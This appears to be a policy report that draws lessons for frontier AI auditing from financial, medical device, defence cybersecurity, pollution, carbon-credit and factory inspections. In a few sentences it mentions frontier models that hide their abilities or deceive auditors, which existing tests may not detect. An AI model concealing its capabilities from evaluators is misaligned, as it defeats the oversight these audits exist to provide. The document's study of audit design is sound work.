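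A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, says that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts. The figure of 312 matches the total number of audits reviewed at the six largest firms, so it leaves out the smaller firms with worse records. Corrections to published accounts, known as restatements, fell from 858 in 2013 to 402 in 2022, according to the NACD, an association of company directors, even though deficiency rates were rising by the end of that period.

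### Whether the 2025 improvement is real

The Big Four's rate fell to 8%, a drop large enough to raise suspicion. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) makes the most detailed case. The earlier trend would have brought the rate down only to between 14% and 17%, and the post puts the odds that chance alone explains the fall at 1 in 14,000. That rules out bad luck in 2024 followed by good luck in 2025, but the fall could still reflect better audits, easier inspections or a change in which audits were inspected.

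The post suggests that the regulator may be responsible. Since early 2025 the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and made it cut staff. Firms can ask the board to remove findings from a draft report, and can then appeal to the SEC. The board dated two of the Big Four reports May 21, 2026, and the other two June 12 and July 22, which might mean that some firms had challenged their findings. The post acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process.

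The firms say their audits improved. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that EY, whose deficiency rate dropped from 28% to 5%, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. EY also cut its workload, dropping 84 audit clients between January 2023 and August 2024 to help improve its audits (CFO Brew, 2025). Deficiency rates have swung widely before. Inspectors faulted 18 of PwC's 60 inspected audits in 2019 and only one of 52 in 2020, as Thomson Reuters reported at the time.

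Results for other firms don't fit neatly with favouritism towards the Big Four. According to Jha, the rate at annually inspected US firms outside the global networks fell from 52% to 18%, and those firms have much less political influence than the Big Four. The rate at foreign members of the global networks rose slightly, from 24% to 26%, which doesn't fit well with a general softening either. Some of the improvement is probably real, but nobody outside the process can say how much.

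The numbers may become harder to compare. The board's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to use firms' own assessments of which clients are risky, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). Inspectors might then inspect more audits, but firms would have some influence over which ones. An AI oversight body could largely avoid this problem by choosing part of its sample at random every year and publishing those results separately.

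### Audit offices that grew quickly

*Growing Pains* (Bills, Swanquist and Whited, 2016) tested whether growth itself harms audit quality, which inspection rates can't show. The study used 17,062 yearly observations of audited companies from 2005 to 2010. It compared clients of local audit offices whose workload had grown over the past year with clients of offices that had grown less, allowing for differences between the clients and between the auditors.

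Clients of the growing offices were more likely to restate their accounts later. They also had larger "discretionary accruals", the part of reported profit that rests on accounting estimates and that a statistical model can't explain. Large discretionary accruals can be a sign that managers are manipulating reported profit and the auditor is allowing it. The harm disappeared after one year. Belonging to a large national network seemed to reduce it slightly, perhaps because an overstretched office could borrow staff, though the evidence for this was limited.

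The study is observational, so quality might have fallen because growing offices attracted worse clients. But quality also fell when the growth came from existing clients, which makes that explanation less likely. The study also doesn't show how fast a new profession can grow before quality suffers, since even the busiest office belonged to a firm with established methods and could recruit trained accountants.

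Although an audit office can do worse work while it is growing, it may do better work once it is large. *The effect of big four office size on audit quality*, which covers 285 offices, found that clients of larger offices had smaller unexplained accruals and that auditors in those offices were more willing to warn that a client might fail.

Frontier AI auditors would probably take longer than a year to recover. A new accountant can do useful supervised work within weeks, but training someone to lead a frontier AI audit would probably take more than a year. AI evaluators also have no national networks to borrow staff from. If the required work rose every year, as it would under the phased schedule set out earlier, audit teams might never get a quiet year to catch up.

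### Small auditors that left after 2002

In a 2011 study, Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox examined small auditors, each with fewer than 100 public clients. More than 600 of them stopped auditing public companies after Sarbanes-Oxley. Compared with the small auditors that stayed, those that left had worse results in reviews of their work and were less likely to have followed the PCAOB's rules.

DeFond and Lennox then tracked the clients of auditors that had left the market, and found that the new auditors were more likely than the old ones to issue a "going concern" warning to investors that a company may not survive the next year. They concluded that the prospect of inspection had pushed weak auditors out.

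This is the best evidence that oversight can reverse the process in which careless auditors drive out careful ones. Inspection threatens a careless firm's whole business but takes up only some of a careful firm's time, whereas the 150-hour rule kept strong candidates out of accounting along with weak ones.

The study has weaknesses, though. A new auditor might issue more warnings out of caution with an unfamiliar client, not because its work is better. The act also raised small firms' other costs, and some may have left the market because a handful of public clients no longer covered the cost of the paperwork. The clients also had other auditors to go to. If six organisations could audit frontier AI developers and inspection drove out two, the other four might have to grow by half, which would bring back the problems that Bills and colleagues found.

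### Whether inspection improves the auditors who stay

In 2017, DeFond and Lennox studied how inspections affected control audits. They compared firms with each other and over time, which removes fixed differences between firms and anything that affected the whole profession in a given year. When inspectors found more deficiencies in a firm's control audits, the firm went on to fail more clients' controls. Many of those clients had errors in their accounts, so the firm wasn't failing them just to look strict. Its fees also rose, presumably because it did more work.

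Foreign companies listed in the United States need an auditor registered with the PCAOB, but some governments, including China's, refused to let PCAOB inspectors in. A 2016 study by Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the inspectors could visit with auditors they could not. Those open to inspection reported more control weaknesses and issued more going-concern warnings, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Because the study grouped auditors by whether inspectors could visit, not whether they had, the results suggest that auditors may improve even before an inspection.

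Neither study observes audit quality directly, and countries that admit foreign inspectors may differ in other ways. However, in *What Are the Trends in PCAOB Inspections and the Reported Audit Deficiencies?*, Webster and Prasad (2020) found no significant change in deficiencies between a firm's first and second inspections, and deficiencies in control audits later rose. Inspectors may have become stricter or chosen harder audits the second time, but an AI oversight body still shouldn't count on one inspection to fix a weak auditor.

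Together, the studies give moderately good support for inspecting auditors from the beginning, but they don't show that inspection can make up for missing skills. The PCAOB mostly pushed trained accountants to do things they already knew how to do, such as collecting more evidence. Telling an AI auditor to test harder for deception would achieve little if neither the inspector nor the auditor has a test that works.

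### The current shortage of accountants

Many leaders in auditing think the profession is short of people again. The Wall Street Journal reported that more than 300,000 American accountants and auditors left their jobs between 2019 and 2021. In Europe, people now disagree about how bad the shortage is. *Is the world really running out of auditors?* (2026), published by ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales, sets out the disagreement.

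Pascal Jauffret of the audit firm Forvis Mazars says that demand for large international audits is growing while the number of firms able to do them shrinks. He blames the shrinking number on firms that prefer consulting, which is more profitable. He also worries about private equity investors, whose many other holdings create conflicts of interest for the audit firms they buy. Forvis Mazars is one of the firms that can do these audits, so it gains if clients think such firms are scarce.

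Hilde Blomme of Accountancy Europe partly agrees. She says the number of auditors is falling in many European countries, and in some of them more are retiring than joining. But she thinks the larger firms may suffer less because recruits find them attractive. Wendy Russell of Grant Thornton UK says the pool for the most complex audits is small because the work demands scale and specialised skill. She also says companies could look beyond the Big Four more often.

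Steve Neal of Shaw Gibbs, a smaller British firm, sees recruitment getting easier as large firms let staff go, but he says many firms are taking on fewer trainees. In an ICAEW survey of mid-sized firms, 40% expected to cut their graduate intake, while 49% expected to hire more school leavers. The staff leaving large firms could ease the shortage now, but cuts in trainee hiring could bring it back in five years, when the trainees not hired today would have been leading audits.

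They are mostly talking about different shortages. Jauffret means a shortage of firms that can audit a multinational, Blomme means a shortage of qualified people, and Neal means a shortage of staff he can hire this year. People are likely to confuse these shortages in frontier AI too, where thousands of people might be able to help with an audit but only a few organisations could lead one.

Local training seems to matter even in a profession as large as financial auditing. *Audit Office Labor Market Proximity and Audit Quality* found that companies were less likely to have errors in their accounts when their auditor's office had more universities within 25 miles. Easier recruitment is a plausible reason, though these offices might have other advantages.

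### What financial auditors had that AI auditors lack

When Sarbanes-Oxley raised demand for auditors after 2002, firms could hire people who already knew how accounts worked and teach them to test controls. American universities award more than 50,000 accounting degrees a year. AI safety fellowships produce about a twentieth as many graduates, few of whom become auditors.

Those recruits could also check a company's accounts against rules specifying what it must report, although accountants still argue about estimates, such as what a failing factory is worth. In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) drew on financial auditing to propose compulsory AI audits under government oversight, and complained that AI had neither audit mandates nor universally accepted standards. Illinois has since mandated AI audits, but there are still no universally accepted standards for them.

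Many of the profession's methods came out of scandals. In 1938 the drug company McKesson & Robbins was found to have faked about $19 million of inventory and unpaid customer bills. Its auditors hadn't visited the warehouses or written to the customers, and American auditors have had to do both ever since. Frontier AI auditors have no comparable routine check for a model that hides what it can do.

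Courts have also spent nearly a century working out what auditors owe to the people who rely on them. In 1931 New York's highest court held, in a case against the firm Touche, that a lender who relied on a careless audit generally couldn't sue the auditor for negligence unless the two had a contract. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that investors suing an auditor under the main federal rule against securities fraud had to prove more than carelessness. These cases let an accounting firm and its insurer estimate what a bad audit might cost. No court has yet decided who can sue if an auditor wrongly reports that a frontier model is safe. Until one does, a large firm with a lot to lose may avoid the work, even if it has the staff.

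## What happened when medical and defence assessors ran short

The European Union and the US Defense Department have each required thousands of companies to get a certificate from an approved outside assessor before there were enough assessors. The EU did this with medical devices, then gave manufacturers up to four and a half more years when their old certificates were about to run out. The Defense Department did it with its contractors' cybersecurity, then suspended the requirement in July 2026, four months before it was due to take effect. Besides the lack of people, governments were slow to approve assessors, and many companies applied late or weren't ready.

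### The breast implant scandal

Before selling most medical devices in the EU, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body. This is an organisation, usually a private company, that a member state has designated to assess products. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had a certificate for its breast implants from the German notified body TÜV Rheinland. For years PIP filled most of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel in its approved design. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusually frequent ruptures. By then around 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants.

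The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test devices, though they had to act on signs that something was wrong. An auditor could therefore have followed the rules and still missed the fraud. Some notified bodies also seemed careless. In 2012 British journalists invented a company with a dangerous hip implant, and at least one notified body raised no objection to the design.

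From 2013, experts from the European Commission and other member states joined national authorities in checking notified bodies. The number of notified bodies fell from roughly 80 to fewer than 60, as some lost their designation and others gave it up. The 2017 Medical Device Regulation then required unannounced visits, more clinical evidence and better qualified staff, and made every notified body reapply for designation.

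### The queue for medical device certificates

Notified bodies could apply for designation from November 2017. A national authority reviewed each application, a joint team visited the applicant, and the applicant fixed any problems the team found before the authority could designate it. The first was designated in January 2019. When the regulation began to apply in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, only 20 notified bodies could issue certificates under it.

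Manufacturers could keep selling most devices already on the market under their old certificates until May 2024 at the latest. Figures published by the European Commission in January 2023 showed that too few old certificates would be replaced in time. In October 2022 there were 22,793 valid old certificates, of which 4,311 would expire in 2023 and another 17,095 in the first five months of 2024. Manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications for new certificates, and notified bodies had issued 1,990. At that pace, the Commission expected about 7,000 new certificates by May 2024. Most notified bodies reported that a certificate took 13 to 18 months.

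In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. To qualify, a manufacturer had to apply by May 2024 and sign a contract with a notified body by September 2024. These conditions were sensible, because without them manufacturers could have put off applying. By late 2024 applications had more than doubled, and about 50 notified bodies could assess them.

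The Commission also reduced the checks on notified bodies, which now face a full reassessment every five years instead of after three years and then every four. In December 2025 it proposed a broader reform that would end the automatic expiry of certificates after five years and let notified bodies do more of their work remotely. These changes would free up assessors' time, but without recertification a device could go longer between thorough checks.

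It isn't clear whether the stricter rules have made devices safer. Under the extension, patients may receive devices certified under the old rules until the end of 2028, more than 18 years after the PIP fraud came to light. Some manufacturers also stopped selling devices in Europe because recertifying them cost too much. Doctors were especially worried about devices with few buyers, such as heart catheters for newborns. A shortage of assessors can therefore prolong the sale of weakly checked products and lead manufacturers to withdraw useful ones.

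### How the Pentagon approves cybersecurity assessors

About 200,000 companies supply the US Defense Department, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Those that hold sensitive but unclassified information have to meet 110 security requirements. For years the department mostly relied on the companies' own word that they complied, but in 2019 its inspector general found that they weren't doing so consistently.

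The US Department of Defense created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check its contractors' cybersecurity. Contractors with less sensitive information would still assess themselves. Those with sensitive defence information would need a certificate from an outside assessment organisation every three years, and government assessors would check the most critical cases. The self-assessment phase began on November 10, 2025. Outside certificates were due to become a common condition of new contracts a year later.

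An assessment organisation must meet 12 conditions before it can issue certificates, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025). These include a background check, a review of foreign ownership, insurance, and a certified assessor and quality lead on staff or under contract. The Cyber AB, the nonprofit that runs the scheme for the Pentagon, checks ten of the 12. Government assessors also test the organisation's own network against the 110 requirements.

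Individual assessors qualify in two stages, first as a certified professional and then as a certified assessor. To lead a team, they need at least five years' experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or audit. They also need a government background investigation, which takes several months according to The Cyber AB (2026).

The number of approved assessors grew quickly as the deadline approached. The first figure below is from ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, and the March figures are from *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a log kept by the compliance software company Secureframe. The others are from GAO and The Cyber AB.

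| Date | Stage of the programme | Approved organisations | Certified assessors | Certificates issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Rules not yet final | 48 | – | – |
| December 2025 | Self-assessment phase | 92 | 633 | – |
| March 2026 | Self-assessment phase | 103 | – | 1,074 |
| August 2026 | Outside certificates suspended | Over 110 | Over 1,100 | About 2,000 |

The number of certified assessors rose by about 74% in eight months. This is the best evidence so far that a mandate attracts assessors, but it shows only how many people qualified. The assessors were also learning to check 110 known requirements, which is much easier than looking for a model's hidden abilities.

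### Whether there was a shortage

When the Defense Department wrote the CMMC rules, it estimated that roughly 80,000 companies would need certification at the level that usually requires an outside assessor. The Small Business Administration's *News release 26-73* (2026) reports that more than 120,000 small firms rely on about 100 approved assessors, but the 120,000 seems to include firms that could assess themselves, and the 100 are organisations, not people. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, made a similar comparison and told reporters that the numbers don't add up.

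People in the industry disagree about whether assessors were scarce. In *CMMC is (Not) Cancelled*, Camejo (2026) says assessment organisations had months-long backlogs and could charge what they liked. Summit 7's *CMMC Phase 2 Suspended with 60 Day Review. What Happens Next?* calls the shortage a myth and says there were enough assessors in April 2026 for roughly 255 teams. Camejo's employer, TrustedSec, and Summit 7 both help contractors prepare for assessments, so both benefit if contractors keep preparing.

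Each could be right about a different period. Between the end of March and mid-August 2026, organisations issued about 930 certificates, or roughly 2,500 a year. That is about ten a year for each of Summit 7's 255 teams, so many teams probably had time to spare, even if the best-known organisations had waiting lists. But if 80,000 contractors each need a certificate every three years, assessors will have to issue about 26,700 a year, and each of the 255 teams will have to finish two assessments a week.

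If a team of three can complete 20 assessments a year, the programme would need about 1,330 teams, or 4,000 assessors. If the number of assessors kept growing by 74% every eight months, it would reach 4,000 in early 2028. The Cyber AB expected enough capacity by the end of 2028, which looks plausible on these assumptions. However, such fast growth rarely lasts, and The Cyber AB has an interest in the programme's survival. The Cyber AB proposes allowing teams of two, which would cut the number of assessors needed by a third.

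### The suspension

In March 2026, GAO warned that the Pentagon hadn't worked out what to do if there were too few private assessors. Officials told GAO that a shortage was outside their control and that they could waive the requirement if necessary. GAO replied that frequent waivers could undermine the programme.

On July 13, the Pentagon suspended the requirement for outside assessments. It kept self-assessments and some government-led checks, and gave a task force 60 days to review the programme, according to *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) from the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. Officials were told in a memo to remove outside assessments from existing contracts as well as new ones, according to Cohen Seglias' *The Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*.

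Davies cited "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity", in a statement quoted in Latham & Watkins' *What Defense Contractors Should Know About DOD Suspension of CMMC Phase 2*. But cost seems to have mattered more. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the effect on small businesses as the main reason for the pause.

The SBA estimated that compliance costs a small firm about $593,800 if it needs an outside assessment and $388,600 if it can assess itself. On those figures, a firm would still pay about 65% of the cost if outside assessments were free, because it would still have to secure its networks. Training more assessors might have shortened the queue and lowered fees, but it wouldn't have removed the main complaint.

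When the pause began, officials wouldn't rule out scrapping the programme (The Next Web, *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*). The review drew more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause (SC Media, *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback*, 2026). In October the task force outlined short- and medium-term changes (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026).

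Assessment firms had invested based on the government's schedule. One in Florida has sued the Pentagon, arguing that it should have gone through public rulemaking before pausing the checks (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*). Firms may wait longer to recruit before the next deadline, as with New York's postponed hiring law.

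Some demand has survived without the government's requirement. Secureframe reports that one large contractor, L3Harris Missile Solutions, had told suppliers to show certificates by July 30, and the government's memo didn't order contractors to drop their own requirements. In a survey covered by MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*, most respondents said they already had a certificate or were still working towards one. The survey came from Redspin, which sells these assessments, and firms that care about certification may have been more likely to answer.

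### Effects on the quality of cybersecurity checks

The approval process had strict requirements, but the Cyber AB did not enforce them consistently. The DoD Inspector General reviewed 11 of the 48 organisations approved by September 2023. The Cyber AB had approved all 11 without adequately checking that they had a certified assessor and a certified quality lead. For four of them, it had not verified that the quality lead was certified, and for two, it had not kept a signed agreement and code of conduct. An approval process can therefore delay qualified applicants without reliably screening out unqualified ones.

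The Inspector General didn't examine whether these organisations assessed contractors well, and there is little evidence on that. There is more reason to doubt self-assessment. The Cyber AB admits that its own self-assessment was less rigorous than the outside assessment that followed, and says IT staff may hesitate to report problems that make them look bad. Government assessors gave one Navy contractor, LOGZONE, a score of −170 on a scale from −203 to 110. In June 2026 LOGZONE paid $507,144 to settle allegations that it had billed the government while failing to meet the security requirements. This is an example of what outside assessments were meant to catch, though one case doesn't show how common such failures are.

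### Separating the causes of delay

Slow approval of notified bodies was clearly a major cause of Europe's queue for certificates at first, since 14 months passed before any body could issue one under the new regulation. In January 2023, 36 notified bodies had been approved and 26 applicants were still waiting. Approving all 26 would have increased the number of bodies by 72%, but capacity would have risen by less, because new bodies tend to be small and hire staff from existing ones.

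The same reasoning applies to CMMC. In December 2025, 14 organisations had passed the government's network assessment but lacked final approval, and another 14 were waiting for the assessment. Approving all 28 would have increased the number of approved organisations by 30% without certifying any new assessors. Faster background checks would have added more capacity, because slow checks were holding up the assessors themselves.

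Late and poor applications caused delays that more assessors could not have fixed. By October 2022, European manufacturers had submitted far fewer applications than there were certificates about to expire, and notified bodies complained that many were incomplete. Some manufacturers had waited because they couldn't find a notified body to take them, so the late applications were partly a result of the assessor shortage. Camejo blames a similar problem in the United States on defence contractors who ignored the 110 requirements for years and then rushed to meet them just before their assessments.

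Camejo also describes how large contractors created unnecessary demand by telling all their suppliers to get certificates, including those that would never handle sensitive information. He suggests starting with the largest companies and gradually lowering the revenue threshold, much as supporters of phased AI mandates propose starting with modest audits.

The balance of causes would be different for frontier AI audits. A rule that covers eight developers wouldn't create a queue of thousands, but so few organisations can do the work that a slow decision on whether to approve even one of them would matter. California's register and any future accreditation scheme should therefore have deadlines for their own decisions, and perhaps let experienced evaluators work provisionally while they wait.

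### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The EU is now using notified bodies for AI. Its AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, identify people by their faces or control medical devices. The code of practice for general-purpose models is separate from these requirements and doesn't use notified bodies.

Providers of most high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, can check their own compliance without an outside assessor. The main exception outside regulated products is biometric systems, such as face recognition. Their providers can assess themselves only if they fully apply recognised technical standards, so delays in writing those standards increase demand for notified bodies. AI in products such as medical devices generally goes to the notified bodies that already assess those products, which adds to the work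 of bodies that have only just begun to clear their backlog.

Member states could start designating notified bodies under the Act in August 2025, but the Commission's public database appears to have listed none in November. That month, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, most of which were due to start in August 2026. The EU has since moved them to December 2027 for systems such as hiring tools and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

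The lack of assessors seems to have been a real but secondary cause. The Commission mostly blamed late technical standards, along with missing guidance and member states' delays in naming the authorities and bodies that would carry out the checks. These problems are connected, because a notified body can't easily train staff or show its competence until it knows what it will be checking. But even with 50 notified bodies ready, most providers would have lacked standards for assessing themselves.

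The Commission also proposed letting an organisation apply once for designation under both the AI Act and the rules for products such as medical devices. This would avoid repeating the slowest part of the medical device reform. But it could result in designating an organisation that has expertise in medical devices but little in machine learning, unless the joint assessment tests for both.

### How to tell whether strict approval improved quality

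Strict approval protects quality only if the assessors it removes are worse than those it keeps. The EU could test this with certificates issued before the 2017 regulation. Researchers would compare recalls and serious incidents for similar devices according to whether the notified body that certified them was later designated under the new rules. If devices certified by bodies that failed or dropped out had caused more harm, the new process probably removed the right bodies. If there were no difference, it may have reduced capacity for little benefit. Researchers would have to allow for bodies that left for other reasons, such as Brexit or having few clients.

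The Pentagon could run a quicker test by giving the same contractor's files, with a few planted security faults, to assessment organisations at different stages of approval. Comparing how many faults the approved organisations and those still waiting found would show whether the remaining steps were useful or only caused delay. Testing organisations that had failed to win approval would also show whether the process was turning away good assessors.

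The suspension also makes it possible to test whether outside assessments improve security. Some contractors that applied for an assessment received it before July 2026, while others were still waiting when the programme stopped and may have cancelled. Government assessors could check a random sample of each group against the 110 requirements. Because both groups had applied, this would be a fairer comparison than one between certified firms and firms that never applied. If the certified group did much better, the Pentagon would have a good reason to bring the assessments back and accept a queue.

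## What lowered the quality of pollution, carbon and factory inspections

Pollution, carbon and factory inspectors have missed problems because they were inexperienced, which is a risk in any field that grows quickly. They have also found problems and kept quiet because the company they were inspecting chose and paid them. The evidence about payment is stronger because researchers in India tested its effect in an experiment.

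### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to get yearly audits. Each plant chose and paid an auditor, who was supposed to measure its pollution in three seasons and report to the state regulator. The rules on skill were fairly strict. Members of each four-person team needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and the team had to renew its certification every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year.

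*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 plants at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit from a central pool, whatever the auditors found. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

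Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors can't have taken all the measurements. When the colleges repeated readings at a sample of these plants, 59% were over the limit for airborne particles. The auditors had reported only 7% over the limit and put 73% of their readings just below it.

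Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80%. Six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. A few extremely dirty plants influenced this estimate, and limiting the effect of the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

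Lack of skill can't explain most of the false reports. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Over the whole experiment, the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system. A firm might have sent its best people to the plants where it expected checks, but that would also have been a response to incentives.

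Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they expected some of them to fail alone. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable despite the repeat checks. Without those checks, an auditor could have kept the higher fee and made up the readings, or taken a bribe. With random assignment but the old fee, auditors wouldn't have been paid enough to cover the cost of the measurements. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began, which is some separate evidence for their effect, although something else could have changed at the same time.

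The blogger gulzar05 (2015) called the old system a straw man, since some Indian states already assigned independent auditors at random for small public works such as school buildings. AI developers mostly choose their own evaluators, though, so the old system is the right comparison for AI, even if it seems obvious that auditors are more honest when the company they audit doesn't pay them.

The research team also tested whether more frequent inspections by the regulator would help. According to an outcome report on Grantome, a database of research grants, compliance improved modestly, but the regulator had to inspect and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up. Adding inspectors therefore seems to have been a less efficient use of staff than giving auditors better incentives.

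Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015, as J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes. India's national Environment Audit Rules, issued in August 2025, also use random assignment and add exams and penalties for auditors, according to a summary by TaxTMI. The benefits may not last. Duflo and colleagues warn that the people who repeat the readings could eventually collude with the auditors.

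### Carbon project validators

The Clean Development Mechanism, created under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, let rich countries meet part of their emissions targets by paying for projects that cut emissions in poorer ones. Project developers hired private validators to check that their projects met the rules. A validator had to decide whether a project would have gone ahead without the money from carbon credits. Nobody can measure that directly, so the work depended on judgement much more than pollution readings did.

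The UN board that ran the scheme registered its first project in November 2004 and its thousandth in April 2008. By then one Norwegian firm, DNV, was validating about half of the projects that applied, according to International Rivers' *Accreditation of Major CDM Auditor, DNV Suspended*.

In late 2008 the CDM Executive Board suspended DNV after a spot check at the firm's Oslo office. The board's *List of non-conformities of DNV* states that the firm hadn't worked out what expertise each technical area required. In a sample of five projects, the inspectors couldn't find evidence that the named experts had contributed to the validations. They also found that an unqualified person had approved a project. DNV replied that the rule on competence was unclear and that its own procedures didn't require some of the missing records. Without adequate records, the board couldn't tell whether the right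 people had done the work.

The CDM Executive Board suspended another large validator, SGS, in September 2009, and TÜV SÜD in March 2010. The board's *TÜV SÜD Industrie Service GmbH Modalities of the Suspension* gives two reasons for suspending TÜV SÜD. The firm had approved some projects despite doubting that they needed the credits, which made the board question whether the firm could resist undue pressure. The firm had also counted three months' work in a technical area as enough experience, and the board disagreed.

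Rapid growth could explain the problems with expertise, since a firm with too much work may hire beginners or assign its experts to too many projects. But the board didn't compare fast-growing validators with slower-growing ones. Validators also had a financial reason to approve projects, because developers could take their next project to another validator. The suspensions show that both kinds of problem existed, but not which lowered quality more.

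The problems seemed to extend beyond a few bad firms. *2010 Rating of Designated Operational Entities (DOEs)* (Schneider and Mohr, 2010), prepared for the conservation group WWF, graded the validators. The best got a D, according to Carbon Market Watch's *TÜV SÜD in the spotlight despite suspension*. SGS's score had risen since the previous year, but DNV's had fallen even though the board had already suspended the firm once.

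Suspending a validator did little to disrupt the supply of credits. An analyst quoted in Eco-Business' *U.N. panel suspends two more carbon emissions auditors* said that TÜV SÜD could continue with existing contracts while it fixed the problems, and that the backlog was so large that credits from other validators' projects would replace its own. A frontier AI regulator would have fewer options because few firms can do the work.

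### The Ali Enterprises certificate

On August 20, 2012, the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi received a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes fire safety. On September 11 a fire at the factory killed more than 250 people. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started it, but the factory had no fire alarms, and workers couldn't get out because exits were locked and windows were barred.

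RINA, an Italian certification company, had issued the certificate without visiting the factory, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*. A local subcontractor, RI&CA, did the audit. The body that accredited RINA to issue SA8000 certificates hadn't accredited RI&CA. RI&CA also had a reputation for approving an unusually large share of factories. RINA stood by the audit and said photographs showed emergency exits. Clean Clothes Campaign wants compensation for the victims, so its account isn't neutral.

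An inspector doesn't need years of training to notice a locked exit, but the factory may have looked different during audits. Survivors said managers threatened to dismiss them unless they lied to auditors, and one worker told Clean Clothes Campaign that fire extinguishers were there only on audit days. Even an honest and competent auditor could have missed some of the hazards after giving notice of a visit.

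Having someone other than the factory pay didn't solve the problem either. In a statement in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi*, the factory's main customer, the German retailer KiK, said it had sent an independent auditor four times, most recently in December 2011, until no fire safety problems were left. KiK was defending itself, and conditions may have worsened after the last visit. But a customer can also want its supplier to pass.

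An AI audit could go wrong in the same way if the lead auditor were only a front for a subcontractor. Brundage and colleagues suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. A signature would mean more if the lead auditor also had to visit the developer and repeat some of the subcontractor's tests.

### What affects the violations that factory auditors report

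*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) covers 16,795 audits that one large auditing company did at 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009. The researchers compared audits of the same factory at different times, so lasting differences between factories couldn't explain the results. They also controlled for changes such as the size of the audit team and how many times auditors had visited before.

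On average, auditors reported 6.5 violations. The table shows how the number varied with the audit team and with who paid. The figure for experience is approximate because it is calculated from the study's rounded results.

| Difference between audits | Violations reported | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer | Incentives |
| A team member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer | Incentives or habit |
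| The most experienced team member had five years at the company instead of one | About 20% more | Skill |
| The best-trained team member had taken seven more courses | About 15% more | Skill |
| A team member had a graduate degree | No clear difference | Skill |
| The team had both men and women, instead of only men | 7% more | Unclear |

Experience and training in audit skills therefore seem to matter at least as much as who pays. Each extra year of experience adds less, and the total benefit peaks after about nine years, based on the rounded figures. Graduate degrees showed no clear benefit, which fits the evidence that an extra year of study didn't produce better accountants.

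An audit that reports more violations isn't always better, because a nervous beginner might write up trivial faults. Short and colleagues had no independent record of what was wrong in each factory, whereas the Gujarat researchers could compare auditors' readings with repeat measurements. The buyer usually decided who would pay, and buyers that paid may have differed in other ways from those that didn't. The 8% is an average for one auditing company, and factories that can choose among companies might pick a more lenient one.

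### Applying the findings to AI

The Gujarat auditors already had the skills they needed, so changing their incentives quickly improved their work. Better incentives may also improve the parts of an AI audit that resemble ordinary compliance work, such as checking whether a developer kept incident records. But they can't make up for the lack of a reliable test for detecting a model that hides its abilities. For that work, the evidence from factory audits on experience and training is probably more relevant.

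Developers usually select the outside assessors who check their safety claims, a practice the Federation of American Scientists criticises. Some developers also pay their assessors, as Anthropic does with Accenture. Brundage and colleagues point out that even an unpaid evaluator may soften a finding to keep its access to future models. Paying evaluators from a central pool wouldn't remove this pressure unless developers also had to give access to whichever evaluator the pool's administrators assigned.

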